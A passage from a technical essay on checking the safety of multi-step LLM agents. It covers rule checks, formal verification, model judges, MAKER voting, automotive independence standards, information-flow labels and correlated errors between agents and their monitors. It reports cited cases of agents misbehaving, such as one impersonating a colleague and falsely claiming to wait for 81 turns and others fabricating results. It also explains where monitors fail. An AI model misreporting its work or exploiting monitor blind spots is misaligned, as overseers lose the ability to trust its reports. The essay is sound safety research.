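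The 43 misses are weaker evidence about models than they seem, because the researchers deliberately left the policy out of the prompt. In one guarded run, the floor overrode Qwen2.5 on 143 of the 166 profiles. The rules alone made no mistakes, so the model added nothing to this decision. A floor is more useful where policy sets a minimum and leaves decisions above it to judgement. For the calendar agent, the floor could require at least the user's approval for a notice containing words from an event that the recipient is not attending.

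Pacella and colleagues say their guarantee holds only if the inputs and the policy are correct. If someone records a contractor as a permanent employee, the code may compute too low a floor and then enforce that floor without error.

### Formal verification and its limits of scale

Formal verification attempts to prove that a property holds in every case a formal model covers. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in agents. Three of the methods they describe aim at proof:

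- Model checking turns a plan into states and transitions and searches them for a violation, much as the Alloy search did for the calendar agent. The number of states grows so quickly that existing verified systems handle only 5 to 30 actions.
- Static analysis inspects a workflow before it runs. One tool checked workflows with up to 5,000 nodes in under a second and found structural defects in about a quarter of the 18 it examined. It needs the whole workflow in advance, which most agents can't provide.
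- Theorem proving shows that a program meets stated conditions. It offers the strongest assurance of the three, but so far only for agents whose behaviour takes the form of code.

Runtime monitors avoid the problem of scale by checking each action just before it happens. They cannot account for actions the agent has not yet chosen, and blocking a bad action does not by itself make the task safe. The Agent-C system applies rules about the order of actions while the model is still writing its tool call. It raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100%. GPT-5 also completed slightly more of its work, because it wrote permitted calls instead of forbidden ones.

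All of these methods require someone to state the property correctly. When GPT-4o translated planning problems from English into a formal language, 96.1% of the results were grammatically valid but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best model trained for the task got the meaning right 34.2% of the time. Newer models probably translate better, but a proof tool can't detect a mistranslation. A builder who proves the wrong property may therefore trust the agent more than a builder who proves nothing.

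Dantas and colleagues found no method that combines reliable proof with scale, correct meaning and useful agents. They also rate the certainty of the evidence as very low for seven of the field's nine main claims, each of which rests on one or two studies in a narrow setting. For example, the 100% compliance figures come from closed domains such as retail and airline bookings.

### Model judges and human reviewers

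Some criteria, such as whether a notice explains more than it should, are hard to write as code or logic. Builders then rely on another language model or a person to check them. Neither is guaranteed to be right, so the builder has to measure how often the checker errs.

Mohammadi's step-checking judge caught every skipped procedure but missed most of the invented statements in the agent's replies. Fifty runs each ended with one of four invented sentences, such as a claim that the agent had cancelled the customer's subscription. The judge caught one of these sentences in all 8 runs where it appeared, but caught the other three in only 1 of 42 runs. In 11 of its 41 misses, the judge mentioned the invented sentence and accepted it.

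Planted faults may also be easier to catch than natural ones. When the same model ran the support desk itself, the rules flagged 13 of its 60 runs, all for stopping too early. The judge caught 6 of those 13, compared with 44 of 50 planted early stops. The models were small, and the smaller of the two judges flagged 397 of the 400 runs, good and bad alike.

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested much stronger judges on recordings of agents using desktop software. For each step, a judge had to identify the sub-goal and decide whether it was feasible, whether the step made progress on it, and whether the step completed it. Averaged over these four judgements, people scored 95.4 out of 100 and the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 82.0. The model was nearly as good as people at recognising a completed sub-goal (94.3 against 97.6) but much worse at judging feasibility (61.9 against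 91.6). It marked 5.1% of cases as infeasible, while people marked 15.3%.

In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) also found that models are too lenient. They tested 20 models on 8,509 steps that people had labelled correct, neutral or wrong. The models were biased towards "correct" and had trouble telling harmless exploration from error. Two human experts working separately agreed on 89.1% of the steps, while three strong models agreed with the experts' final labels only 67% to 72% of the time. The experts had seen those three models' labels as a reference, which if anything should have raised the models' agreement with the experts.

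The other checks are measured against human review, but human review is slow. Annotators for *OSWorld-Pro* spent 5 to 20 hours on each task, while the best model judge cost about $250 in total. People also agreed least on feasibility and progress, the two judgements on which the models did worst. A clearer criterion would probably help both.

Judges are even worse at finding the step that caused a failure. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports a test on teams of agents in which GPT-4o named the responsible agent in 60% of failed runs but the right step in only 7%. For *ReCast* (2026), researchers asked three much newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, to find the faulty step in 1,496 failed runs. All three models agreed in 766 cases, and people had to settle 384. Even when the models agreed, they could have been wrong.

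| Check | What it can guarantee | How it tends to err |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | The written condition holds, if the inputs are correct | Misses whatever its author left out, and may block good steps if too strict |
| Formal verification | The property holds in every case the formal model covers | The property or the model of the agent may be wrong |
| Model judge | Nothing beyond its measured error rates | Accepts plausible claims and is lenient where the criterion is vague |
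| Human review | Nothing beyond its measured error rates | Reviewers disagree on vague criteria and are too slow to check every step |

For the last two rows, a measured rate applies only to the kind of step tested. The screener, for example, recognised illnesses but missed many clinics. The builder therefore needs a separate rate for each hazard on the list.

### How errors grow with the length of a task

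Suppose each step succeeds with probability *p*, steps fail independently, and any failure ruins the task. The chance that all *s* steps succeed is *p*ˢ. With 99% success per step, the calendar agent's five steps all succeed about 95% of the time, but 100 steps all succeed only 37% of the time, and 1,000 steps about 0.004% of the time. For all 100 steps to succeed 95% of the time, each step would have to succeed 99.95% of the time.

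Checking each step can slow this decline. If the check catches 90% of bad steps and the agent redoes those steps, about one accepted step in 1,000 is bad instead of one in 100. The chance that all 100 steps succeed rises from 37% to about 90%. This works only for steps that the agent can redo, which excludes actions such as sending an email.

The chance of a false alarm grows in the same way. If a check wrongly rejects 1% of good steps and the harness stops the run at every rejection, 63% of flawless 100-step runs will not finish. The people running the agent might then switch the check off.

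The formula is too pessimistic where agents can recover from errors. In the four sets of tasks that Fan and colleagues used, between 3.8% and 14.0% of the steps in successful runs were wrong. The formula can be too optimistic where one error makes later ones more likely. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude read 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The error that led to the failure typically occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something contradicted the error before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on the evidence.

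One agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was located. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A check on any one of those turns could easily have passed, because waiting is sensible for an agent that has asked the right person. A check that compared the message's recipient with the person the agent was supposed to ask would have caught the error at the start.

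These percentages depend on a single model, Claude, which analyzed the runs and reported high confidence in only 38 of its 95 analyses. They still suggest that checks are most useful early in a run, and that they should compare the agent's beliefs with the outside world as well as with the agent's previous step.

### MAKER's million steps

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, describe MAKER, a system that corrects errors at every step. They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

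MAKER has three parts:

- One agent per step: each call to the model makes a single move. It receives the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returns the next move and the new position.
- Voting: the system samples answers to the same step until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other.
- Red flags: the system discards any reply that is too long or in the wrong format and asks again. It doesn't try to repair the reply, because confused reasoning often produces both faults.

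Suppose that each vote is right with probability *p* and that all wrong votes go to the same rival answer, which is the worst case because wrong votes spread over several rivals would do less harm. If the right answer wins after the rival has received *w* votes, the right answer has *w* + *k* votes. Each possible sequence of these votes has probability *p*ʷ⁺ᵏ(1 − *p*)ʷ.

Now swap every right vote in that sequence for a wrong one and every wrong vote for a right one. The rival wins instead, and the probability is *p*ʷ(1 − *p*)ʷ⁺ᵏ. Dividing the second probability by the first gives ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ, whatever *w* is. Every way of winning has a mirror image of this kind, so the total chance of losing is ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ times the total chance of winning. The two chances add up to 1, which gives:

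chance that the right answer wins a step = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

The chance of completing the whole task is this number raised to the power *s*. For *p* = 0.99, the results are:

| Lead required (*k*) | Chance of a wrong step | Chance that all 1,048,575 steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | About 1 in 96 million | 99% |

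Requiring the winning answer to lead by one more vote makes an error about 99 times rarer, but raises the number of votes per step only from about three to about four. The required lead therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even a much longer task needs only slightly more votes per step.

For the full run, Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that was modest even by 2025 standards, with *k* = 3. Roughly one in 1,000 of its short replies was wrong, a rate at which the formula predicts a 99.9% chance of success. MAKER completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

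However, the errors in individual votes clustered on certain steps. If every step had been equally hard, the first two votes should both have been wrong on only one or two steps in the whole run. When the researchers kept overlong replies and repaired faulty formatting, both votes were wrong on many more steps. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, and discarding them removed some of the clusters.

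Step 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting, far more than any other. One peg held a stack with disk 14 at the bottom and disk 2 on top. Two wrong answers received votes, and in sample replies for both, the model mistook disk 14 for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto the stack. The two answers placed disk 13 at opposite ends of the list of disks, so MAKER counted votes for the same illegal move separately. The right answer still won, and its lead kept growing when the researchers drew more samples. But this step shows that a particular input can make an otherwise reliable model repeat a mistake.

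### Which agent tasks meet MAKER's conditions

Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps, so the model only had to carry out instructions. Each step had exactly one right answer, so the system could count votes by looking for identical text. No wrong answer was more likely than the right one.

If that last condition fails, voting makes matters worse. Suppose the calendar agent includes the clinic's name in a notice 60% of the time and leaves it out 40% of the time, and the vote treats these as two competing answers. The safe version, without the name, wins 23% of the time with *k* = 3 and less than 2% of the time with *k* = 10. In the onboarding study, Qwen2.5 never chose human approval for any of the 43 sensitive profiles in three runs, so a vote among those runs would have confirmed the wrong level every time. Taking a majority of three judgements also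 didn't help catch the invented promises in Mohammadi's support desk, because all three usually missed the same ones.

Routine steps with short, definite answers come closest to meeting the conditions. Examples include copying the total from a receipt, matching an invoice to an order and moving a calendar entry to an agreed time. But ordinary code can check many of these with very little computation. The same is true of the Towers of Hanoi, which a few lines of code can solve completely. Voting is most useful for steps that have one right answer but no simple rule for recognising it, such as reading the total from a blurred photo.

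Most of the interesting work of an agent falls outside this range. There can be several good new times for the meeting, and two equally good notices will rarely match word for word. A model could judge whether two notices mean the same thing, but its own errors would then be included in the count. An agent that plans as it goes also has no fixed division into steps. Meyerson and colleagues began to address this by having models propose and vote on the division as well. The system solved every five-digit multiplication in the test and 95% of the six-digit ones, but multiplication has a single right answer that is easy to define.

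The million-step run is therefore strong evidence that small errors don't have to accumulate when a task has the right structure, but it doesn't show that a typical office task has that structure.

### How large a step should be

Very small steps are cheapest under MAKER's formulas. If one call makes *m* moves and votes count only when the whole sequence matches, the expected cost is roughly proportional to 1/*p*ᵐ⁻¹. At *p* = 0.99, ten moves per call cost about 9% more than single moves, 100 cost 2.7 times as much and 1,000 cost about 23,000 times as much. The cost rises because long sequences almost never match exactly, so the system has to keep sampling.

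Small units also make checking easier. Han, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, found that model monitors separated good actions from bad ones best when they reviewed one or two at a time. When they reviewed longer stretches, they rejected more but were no better at telling good from bad.

But a step can be too small to contain the context a check needs. A checker can easily verify the step "Copy this phrase into the message", but it can't tell from that step whether Bob should see the phrase. One system in the survey by Dantas and colleagues worked best when it examined five robot actions together, because it was looking for faults such as missing prerequisites, which only show up across several actions. The best size therefore depends on the fault as well as the checker.

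The builder can keep an action small and still give its check more context. For example, the check on a single `send_email` call can also receive the attendee list and the source of each detail in the message. This takes more compute than checking the message alone, and the extra text may make a model judge less accurate, so the builder should include only what the criterion requires.

It also helps to split a step where the criterion for checking it changes. Writing the notice involves deciding which facts to disclose and how to phrase them. If the agent first lists the facts it plans to disclose, a rule can check whether the recipient is allowed to know each one. A separate call can then write the message from the approved list alone. That call could still invent something, so the final text also needs checking, but the checker can now compare it with the list. The user loses some flexibility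 because the agent can no longer add a helpful explanation that nobody approved, though in the medical appointment case the builder wanted to prevent such additions.

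## When steps and their checks are independent enough

A check's measured catch rate can be misleading if the check fails on the same errors the step tends to make. The Independence premise limits these shared failures and rules out faults that spread undetected from step to step. Car-safety engineers have separate names for these two problems, and a safeguard against one often does not prevent the other.

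### Interference and common causes

exida, a company that certifies safety-critical products, explains the terms in the 2011 edition of the car-safety standard ISO 26262. An element is a system or any part of one. The failures of two elements can depend on each other in two ways:

- A cascading failure starts in one element and makes another fail. For example, if step 1 reads the calendar in the wrong time zone, step 5 announces the wrong hour.
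- A common-cause failure happens when a single event or root cause makes several elements fail. For example, one model may misread "Riverside follow-up" both when it writes the notice and when it screens it, although neither role passed a fault to the other.

In both cases, engineers can't find the probability that both elements fail by multiplying the two separate probabilities.

Freedom from interference means that no cascading failure between the elements violates a safety goal. Independence is stricter, because it also rules out common-cause failures that violate one. Freedom from interference still allows harmless cascades, such as a spelling mistake that travels from the calendar into the notice. (One clause of the standard uses "interference" more narrowly, for faults that spread from an element with a lower safety level to one with a higher level. Here it means any fault in one part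 that causes a fault in another.)

A step and its check can fail together even when neither influences the other, for instance when the same model performs both in separate contexts.

### When two parts can share a strict requirement

ISO 26262 assigns hazards safety levels from A, the least strict, to D, the strictest. Hazards below A are rated QM, which requires only normal quality management. Higher levels usually cost more to meet, so engineers want to avoid applying level D to every component.

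In *Assisted Assignment of Automotive Safety Requirements*, Azevedo, Parker and colleagues describe how two components can split a hazard's safety level between them if the hazard occurs only when both fail. Each level has a number (QM = 0, A = 1, B = 2, C = 3, D = 4), and the two components' numbers must add up to at least the hazard's. A level D requirement can therefore become two level B requirements, or one at level A and one at level C. These levels set how strictly engineers must develop each component but don't estimate how often it will fail.

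Engineers may split a requirement this way only if the two parts are sufficiently independent. They have to show this with a dependent failure analysis, which looks for cascading failures and common causes that could defeat both parts. If they can't, each part keeps the original level (Sari and Reuss, 2019, *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems*). ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* (2018 edition) covers both the split and the analysis, and has an annex on identifying dependent failures.

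The rule applies to redundant parts, but the steps of a task usually form a chain. Azevedo and colleagues note that a failure that causes a hazard by itself keeps the hazard's full level. An error in any of the calendar agent's five steps can give Bob the wrong time, so by this rule every step would keep the full level, and dividing the task into more steps wouldn't lower it for any of them.

The calendar agent causes a leak only if the writer produces a bad draft and the screener misses it, so the step and its check are redundant. If those two failures are independent, the writer and the screener could each meet level B and together satisfy level D. But if one model fills both roles and misreads the title in both, that misreading is enough to cause a leak by itself (a one-event cut set), so protection against it must still meet level D.

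ISO 26262 doesn't transfer directly to agents, though. It covers hazards from malfunctions and excludes nominal performance. A model that misjudges a title may be working as its developers built it. Automated driving raises a similar problem, so Sari and Reuss propose ways to extend dependent failure analysis to the shortcomings of the technology.

### Channels between steps and their barriers

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that in multi-agent systems, one agent's output becomes another's input, so an unchecked error can pass to later agents. Steps within a single agent are connected in more ways, because they often also share a context, a memory and a set of files.

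| Channel | How a fault could spread in the calendar agent | Barrier | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared context | The writing step sees the appointment, which only the conflict-finding step needed | A separate context for each step | Anything the builder puts in the new context |
| Memory | A wrong note from last month that Bob likes full explanations affects today's message | Entries that carry their source and expire | Wrong entries from a trusted source |
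| Files | One step overwrites the attendee list that another step reads | Read-only copies | Errors already in the copy |
| Permissions | The conflict-finding step moves a meeting | Least privilege, meaning each step gets only the tools it needs | Misuse of a tool the step does need |
| Free text | A remark about a clinic in one step's summary ends up in the email | A typed interface, meaning fixed fields with a stated kind of value | A wrong value of the right kind |

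With a typed interface, step 4 could pass step 5 a meeting identifier, a start time with its time zone and a list of attendees. There would be no field for mentioning a clinic. Adding a "notes" field for convenience would let such details through again. The interface can also reject a time that has no time zone, but it can't detect a wrong time zone.

Least privilege is similarly limited. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes access control as a yes-or-no decision. Step 5 needs `send_email`, so access control allows the call whether the message contains a new time or a diagnosis. The paper recommends adding information-flow control, in which labels follow the data from step to step.

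### Labels that follow the data

A label usually records a piece of data's confidentiality (who may see it) and integrity (how far to trust the sources that influenced it). The harness compares the labels with a policy before each tool call (*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, 2026).

The harness also needs a rule for text that combines several sources. *APPA* (2026), which describes one such system, gives each piece of data a set of permitted readers *R* and a level of trust *t*. Combining two pieces gives:

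(*R*₁, *t*₁) combined with (*R*₂, *t*₂) = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, the lower of *t*₁ and *t*₂)

When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result may go only to people who could read both, and it is only as trustworthy as the less trusted piece. Suppose Bob, Carol and the user may all read the new meeting time, but only the user may read the appointment. If the agent writes a notice from both, only the user may read it, so the harness refuses to send it to Bob.

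In *SPA* (2026), text keeps its label when it is rewritten. A summary of an untrusted email is still untrusted, so an attacker can't use a summarising model to make malicious text trusted. The system rejects a tool call if even one argument is unsuitable.

But labels can spread too far. Once the writing model has read the whole calendar, the labels block every notice. The cautious policy that Doshi and colleagues considered would do the same. *Sightline* (2026) calls the unnecessary spread of labels "label creep".

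One solution is Simon Willison's dual-LLM pattern, in which a privileged model can call tools but never sees untrusted data, and a quarantined model reads that data but has no tools. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets the quarantined model keep its tools but uses labels to limit what it may do after it has read untrusted data.

Sightline instead estimates which inputs influenced a tool call and keeps only their labels. In one experiment, a policy that used these labels blocked all 34 tool calls that would have carried out an attack, and Sightline removed significantly more label creep than six of seven alternatives. However, it lost the labels for a small share of the attack's input-output pairs. A builder who uses Sightline replaces an exact rule with an estimate, so the safety case should include the estimate's error rate.

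Labels also don't show whether a value is true. The wrong meeting time may come from a trusted source, and Bob is allowed to read it, so it passes every label check. Catching the error requires comparing the time with something outside the chain, such as the time zone in the user's account settings.

### What a shared misunderstanding costs

Barriers between steps do little about common causes, which can make both a step and its check fail, and the effect can be surprisingly large. Suppose a step makes an error 1% of the time and its check misses 5% of errors. If these failures are independent, an error gets through in 1% × 5% = 0.05% of runs, or one in 2,000.

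Now suppose that 30% of the step's errors come from a misunderstanding that the check fully shares. The check misses all of those, and 5% of the rest:

1% × (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.05) = 0.335%

That is about one run in 300, almost seven times as many as before. The check now misses 33.5% of the step's errors, although a test on planted errors unrelated to the misunderstanding would still measure its miss rate as 5%.

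Reliability engineers call the share of failures that have a common cause the beta factor. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies this measure to AI systems that check other AI systems. The table keeps the 1% and 5% from the example and varies only the beta factor. In the last column, the same misunderstanding affects the second check, which otherwise fails independently.

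| Beta factor | Errors that pass one check | Errors that pass two similar checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.05% | 0.0025% |
| 5% | 0.098% | 0.052% |
| 30% | 0.335% | 0.302% |
| 46% | 0.487% | 0.461% |
| 90% | 0.905% | 0.900% |

The second check reduces errors twentyfold without a common cause, but only about threefold with a beta factor of 30%. Ghanem and Al-Bander show that, in this model, adding similar reviewers can't lower the error rate below the common-cause share, so one reviewer with different weaknesses can do better than any number of similar ones. For the same reason, improving the check's miss rate from 5% to 1% lowers the total error rate only from 0.335% to 0.307%, while reducing the beta factor from 30% to 10% lowers it to 0.145%.

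According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, the beta factors expected under an industrial safety standard are about 0.5% to 5% for diverse programmable electronics. They consider 46% the highest value consistent with measurements of a panel of language models from seven families, and they call the comparison indicative. They assume 90% for two systems from the same family. None of these figures comes from measuring an agent and its own check.

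### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, all the versions run on the same input, and the majority decides the output. Software engineers once hoped that the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. After passing 200 random tests, the programs ran on a million more, and the researchers compared the results with those of a program that had already undergone several million tests.

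Of the 27 programs, 23 passed more than 99.9% of tests, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed.

About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. For example, more than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle between them, and forgot that 180 degrees counts as well as zero. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities, so separating the teams had not prevented them from making the same mistakes.

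Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, and that compilers and tests are better at finding one person's unusual slips than subtle misconceptions that many people share. If so, thorough testing lowers a program's failure rate but can leave it with a higher proportion of shared faults. The same could happen when a builder improves an agent and its screener with the same test set.

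Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. They also limited the result to the program they had tested. Some supporters of the method still objected, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had described their work inaccurately.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. It used the original specification, three programming languages and models from several companies, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 initial tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times. If the programs failed independently, this would be expected about 115 times.

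Much of the overlap came from one geometry mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be far larger than the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake appeared in programs in all three languages and from several agents.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote among three. However, one very poor program failed 10,469 times and accounts for more than half of the 387, so much of the gain came from outvoting it. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times. Voting is good at removing errors peculiar to one program, but errors that programs share limit how far it can reduce failures.

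### Correlated errors between language models

Models from different companies may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models' mistakes matched in two large sets of multiple-choice results. In one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choices would match a third of the time. In the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

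Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. When a model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same answer 99.9% of the time, though the researchers knew of no public link between the two. An assessor therefore can't rely on suppliers' names to establish independence.

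Shared errors also distort the results when one model judges another. Kim and colleagues used a judge model's own answers to mark other models' answers. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked wrong answers as correct when they matched its own. It sometimes overrated models from its own company especially heavily.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that corrects for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree fairly often even if their errors are unrelated. The basic form of the measure is:

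similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The measure is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always agree. The researchers' version also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for the models' confidence.

Nine LLM judges marked the answers of 39 models, and all gave higher marks to models that resembled them. The correlation between similarity and marks was between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Across 130 models, more capable models also made more similar errors.

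If that trend has continued, a stronger screener could share more errors with a stronger agent. But in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems, and the stronger models failed in more distinctive ways than the weaker ones.

The two results may be compatible, because the studies measured different things. Kim and colleagues tested whether two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Nogueira and colleagues tested whether two programs fail the same tests more often than chance would predict. If the programs fail *F*₁ and *F*₂ of *T* tests, the overlap expected by chance is *F*₁ × *F*₂ / *T*. Strong models could fail on the same tests less often and still make the same mistake when they do. All three studies used models well behind today's best, so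 the direction of the trend is uncertain.

Nogueira and colleagues still found that programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would if their failures were independent, especially on edge cases such as the largest permitted input. Voting among five programs gave 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, and only 24% when all five came from one model. Changing the prompt, even to request an unconventional solution, made almost no difference.

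Having a model work in two different languages helps somewhat more. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) examined pairs of incorrect formal specifications that models had written. On one benchmark, 25.2% of pairs in the same language had the same wrong meaning, compared with 21.9% of pairs in different languages. On a second benchmark, the rates were 10.1% and 5.7%.

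### How many opinions a panel provides

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent votes a panel of judges is worth. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number is:

effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × φ)

Nine models from seven families classified whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models together were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with similarly correlated errors could not raise that number above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel as a whole was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member.

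Some of the shared "errors" on these items may be reasonable minority readings, because the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people and the sample deliberately included sentences on which people disagreed. On a clearer task, judging facts about products, *SynthAVE* (2026) found that 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, although the panel beat each of its members. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so using judges from different families reduces the correlation but still leaves a substantial amount.

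Results for stronger models on agent tasks look more promising. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. Their errors overlapped by an average of 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks, and each model had its own pattern of strictness. Whether this much overlap is consistent with independence depends on how often the models err. If overlap means the number of errors two judges share divided by the number that either made, independent judges that are each wrong 10% of the time would overlap by about 5%, and those wrong 30% of the time by about 18%.

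### A fresh context does not remove shared errors

Separate contexts are a good barrier against interference, but that alone doesn't make a model in a fresh context a reliable check on its own work. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of self-checking with six small open-weight models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six, in a fresh context and without knowing which model had written them.

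All six models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models'. The odds of acceptance were between 2.3 and 8.5 times higher for their own errors, after the researchers accounted for how lenient each judge was and how persuasive each model's errors were. At those odds, a judge that accepts half of other models' errors would accept between 70% and 90% of its own.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a judge may accept its own wrong answer just because the question is hard, and recommends checking whether the judge would also accept another model's equally wrong answer. Jin and colleagues made this kind of comparison, and the preference for the judge's own answers remained.

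Hiding the first answer didn't solve the problem either. Models that answered again without seeing it repeated the original error or gave a compatible one 79% of the time. Asking for a specific observation that could prove the answer wrong helped more. Jin and colleagues had the model identify the feature that distinguishes its answer from an alternative, look for that feature in a fresh context without seeing either answer, and decide from the observation alone. This reduced false acceptance by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that only hid the answer.

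The calendar agent's screener could work similarly. The builder could ask it which calendar event each phrase comes from, instead of whether the notice is appropriate, and have code look up whether Bob is attending that event. The model could still trace a phrase to the wrong event, but it would no longer have to judge what is private. The percentages come from small models working on medical images, which are unusually difficult, so they are weak evidence of how a current model would do when reading email.

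Different models can also miss the same errors. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) planted wrong intermediate numbers in solutions to mathematics problems, and every judge it tested accepted between 86% and 100% of these solutions. A vote among those judges would have accepted most of them too.

### A test for an assessor

An assessor can begin by listing everything the step and its check both depend on. Ghanem and Al-Bander list such dependencies, including the model's family and version, the data that shaped its behaviour, the tools and connectors, the guardrails and the hosting, and they treat undisclosed components as a reason to doubt independence. For the calendar agent, the assessor should add the calendar entries and the builder's instructions.

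Fixed rules can also share causes of error with the agent they check. A hand-written rule has no training in common with the model, but if `list_events` returns only part of the calendar, both the agent and the rule work from incomplete data. The same person may also have written the agent's instructions and the rule, and misunderstood the policy in both. A habit can also be a shared cause of errors. In *K-Bench* (2026), which examined agents on real scientific requests, 94% of runs with fabricated results also overstated their conclusions. The researchers trace several such errors to the agents' habit of presenting a complete account whether or not the work is finished.

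The assessor next injects faults, and where they are placed determines what is tested. To test for interference, the assessor can change the time zone in step 1 and see how many later steps use the wrong hour before a check catches it. Putting a private phrase directly into the draft tests only the screener. To test for a common cause, the assessor has to put the fault in something that both the step and its check use, for example by giving an appointment an ambiguous title and letting the agent write its own notice.

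The assessor then counts joint failures. Suppose the agent handles 20,000 invented calendars in which the assessor knows every private detail. It writes 200 leaking drafts, and the screener passes 67 of them. If the screener misses 5% of planted leaks, independence predicts only 10. Solving the earlier formula for the beta factor gives:

(67/200 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05) = 0.30

This could overstate the common cause, because planted leaks may be easier to spot. Testing the screener on another model's leaking drafts would help separate the two explanations. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) cautions that a judge that is generous to every model can appear to favour its own model family, so the assessor also needs to compare the screener with other judges on the same drafts.

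Even without that diagnosis, the safety case should use the measured rate of 0.335% (67 leaks passed in 20,000 runs) instead of the 0.05% from multiplication. The assessor can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.41% for calendars like those in the test.

A check's measured error rate can also become outdated. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found that wrong outputs from stronger models pass a fixed check more often, and advises measuring the error rate again whenever the model that produces the work changes.

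This test cannot confirm very low leak rates. The assessor needs about 6,000 runs without a leak to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in 2,000 leaks, and about three million to show that fewer than one in a million does. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical systems need. A builder who needs a lower rate than testing can confirm has to remove the shared cause, which for the calendar agent means keeping the appointment's title away from the step that writes the email.

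## Whether safe steps add up to a safe task

An agent can satisfy the premises about records, coverage, checks and independence and still do harm. It did so with the two Mill Street notices, which revealed the diagnosis only when read together. The remaining premise, Composition, is that if the other premises hold and every step passes, the whole task is acceptably safe. Whether that is true depends largely on which harm the builder wants to exclude.

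### Contracts between steps

Assume-guarantee reasoning is a standard method in software engineering for drawing conclusions about a whole system from its parts. Engineers give each part a contract that states what it may assume about its input and what it then guarantees about its output. When the parts are steps in a sequence and each step's guarantee satisfies the next step's assumption, engineers can check the sequence one step at a time.

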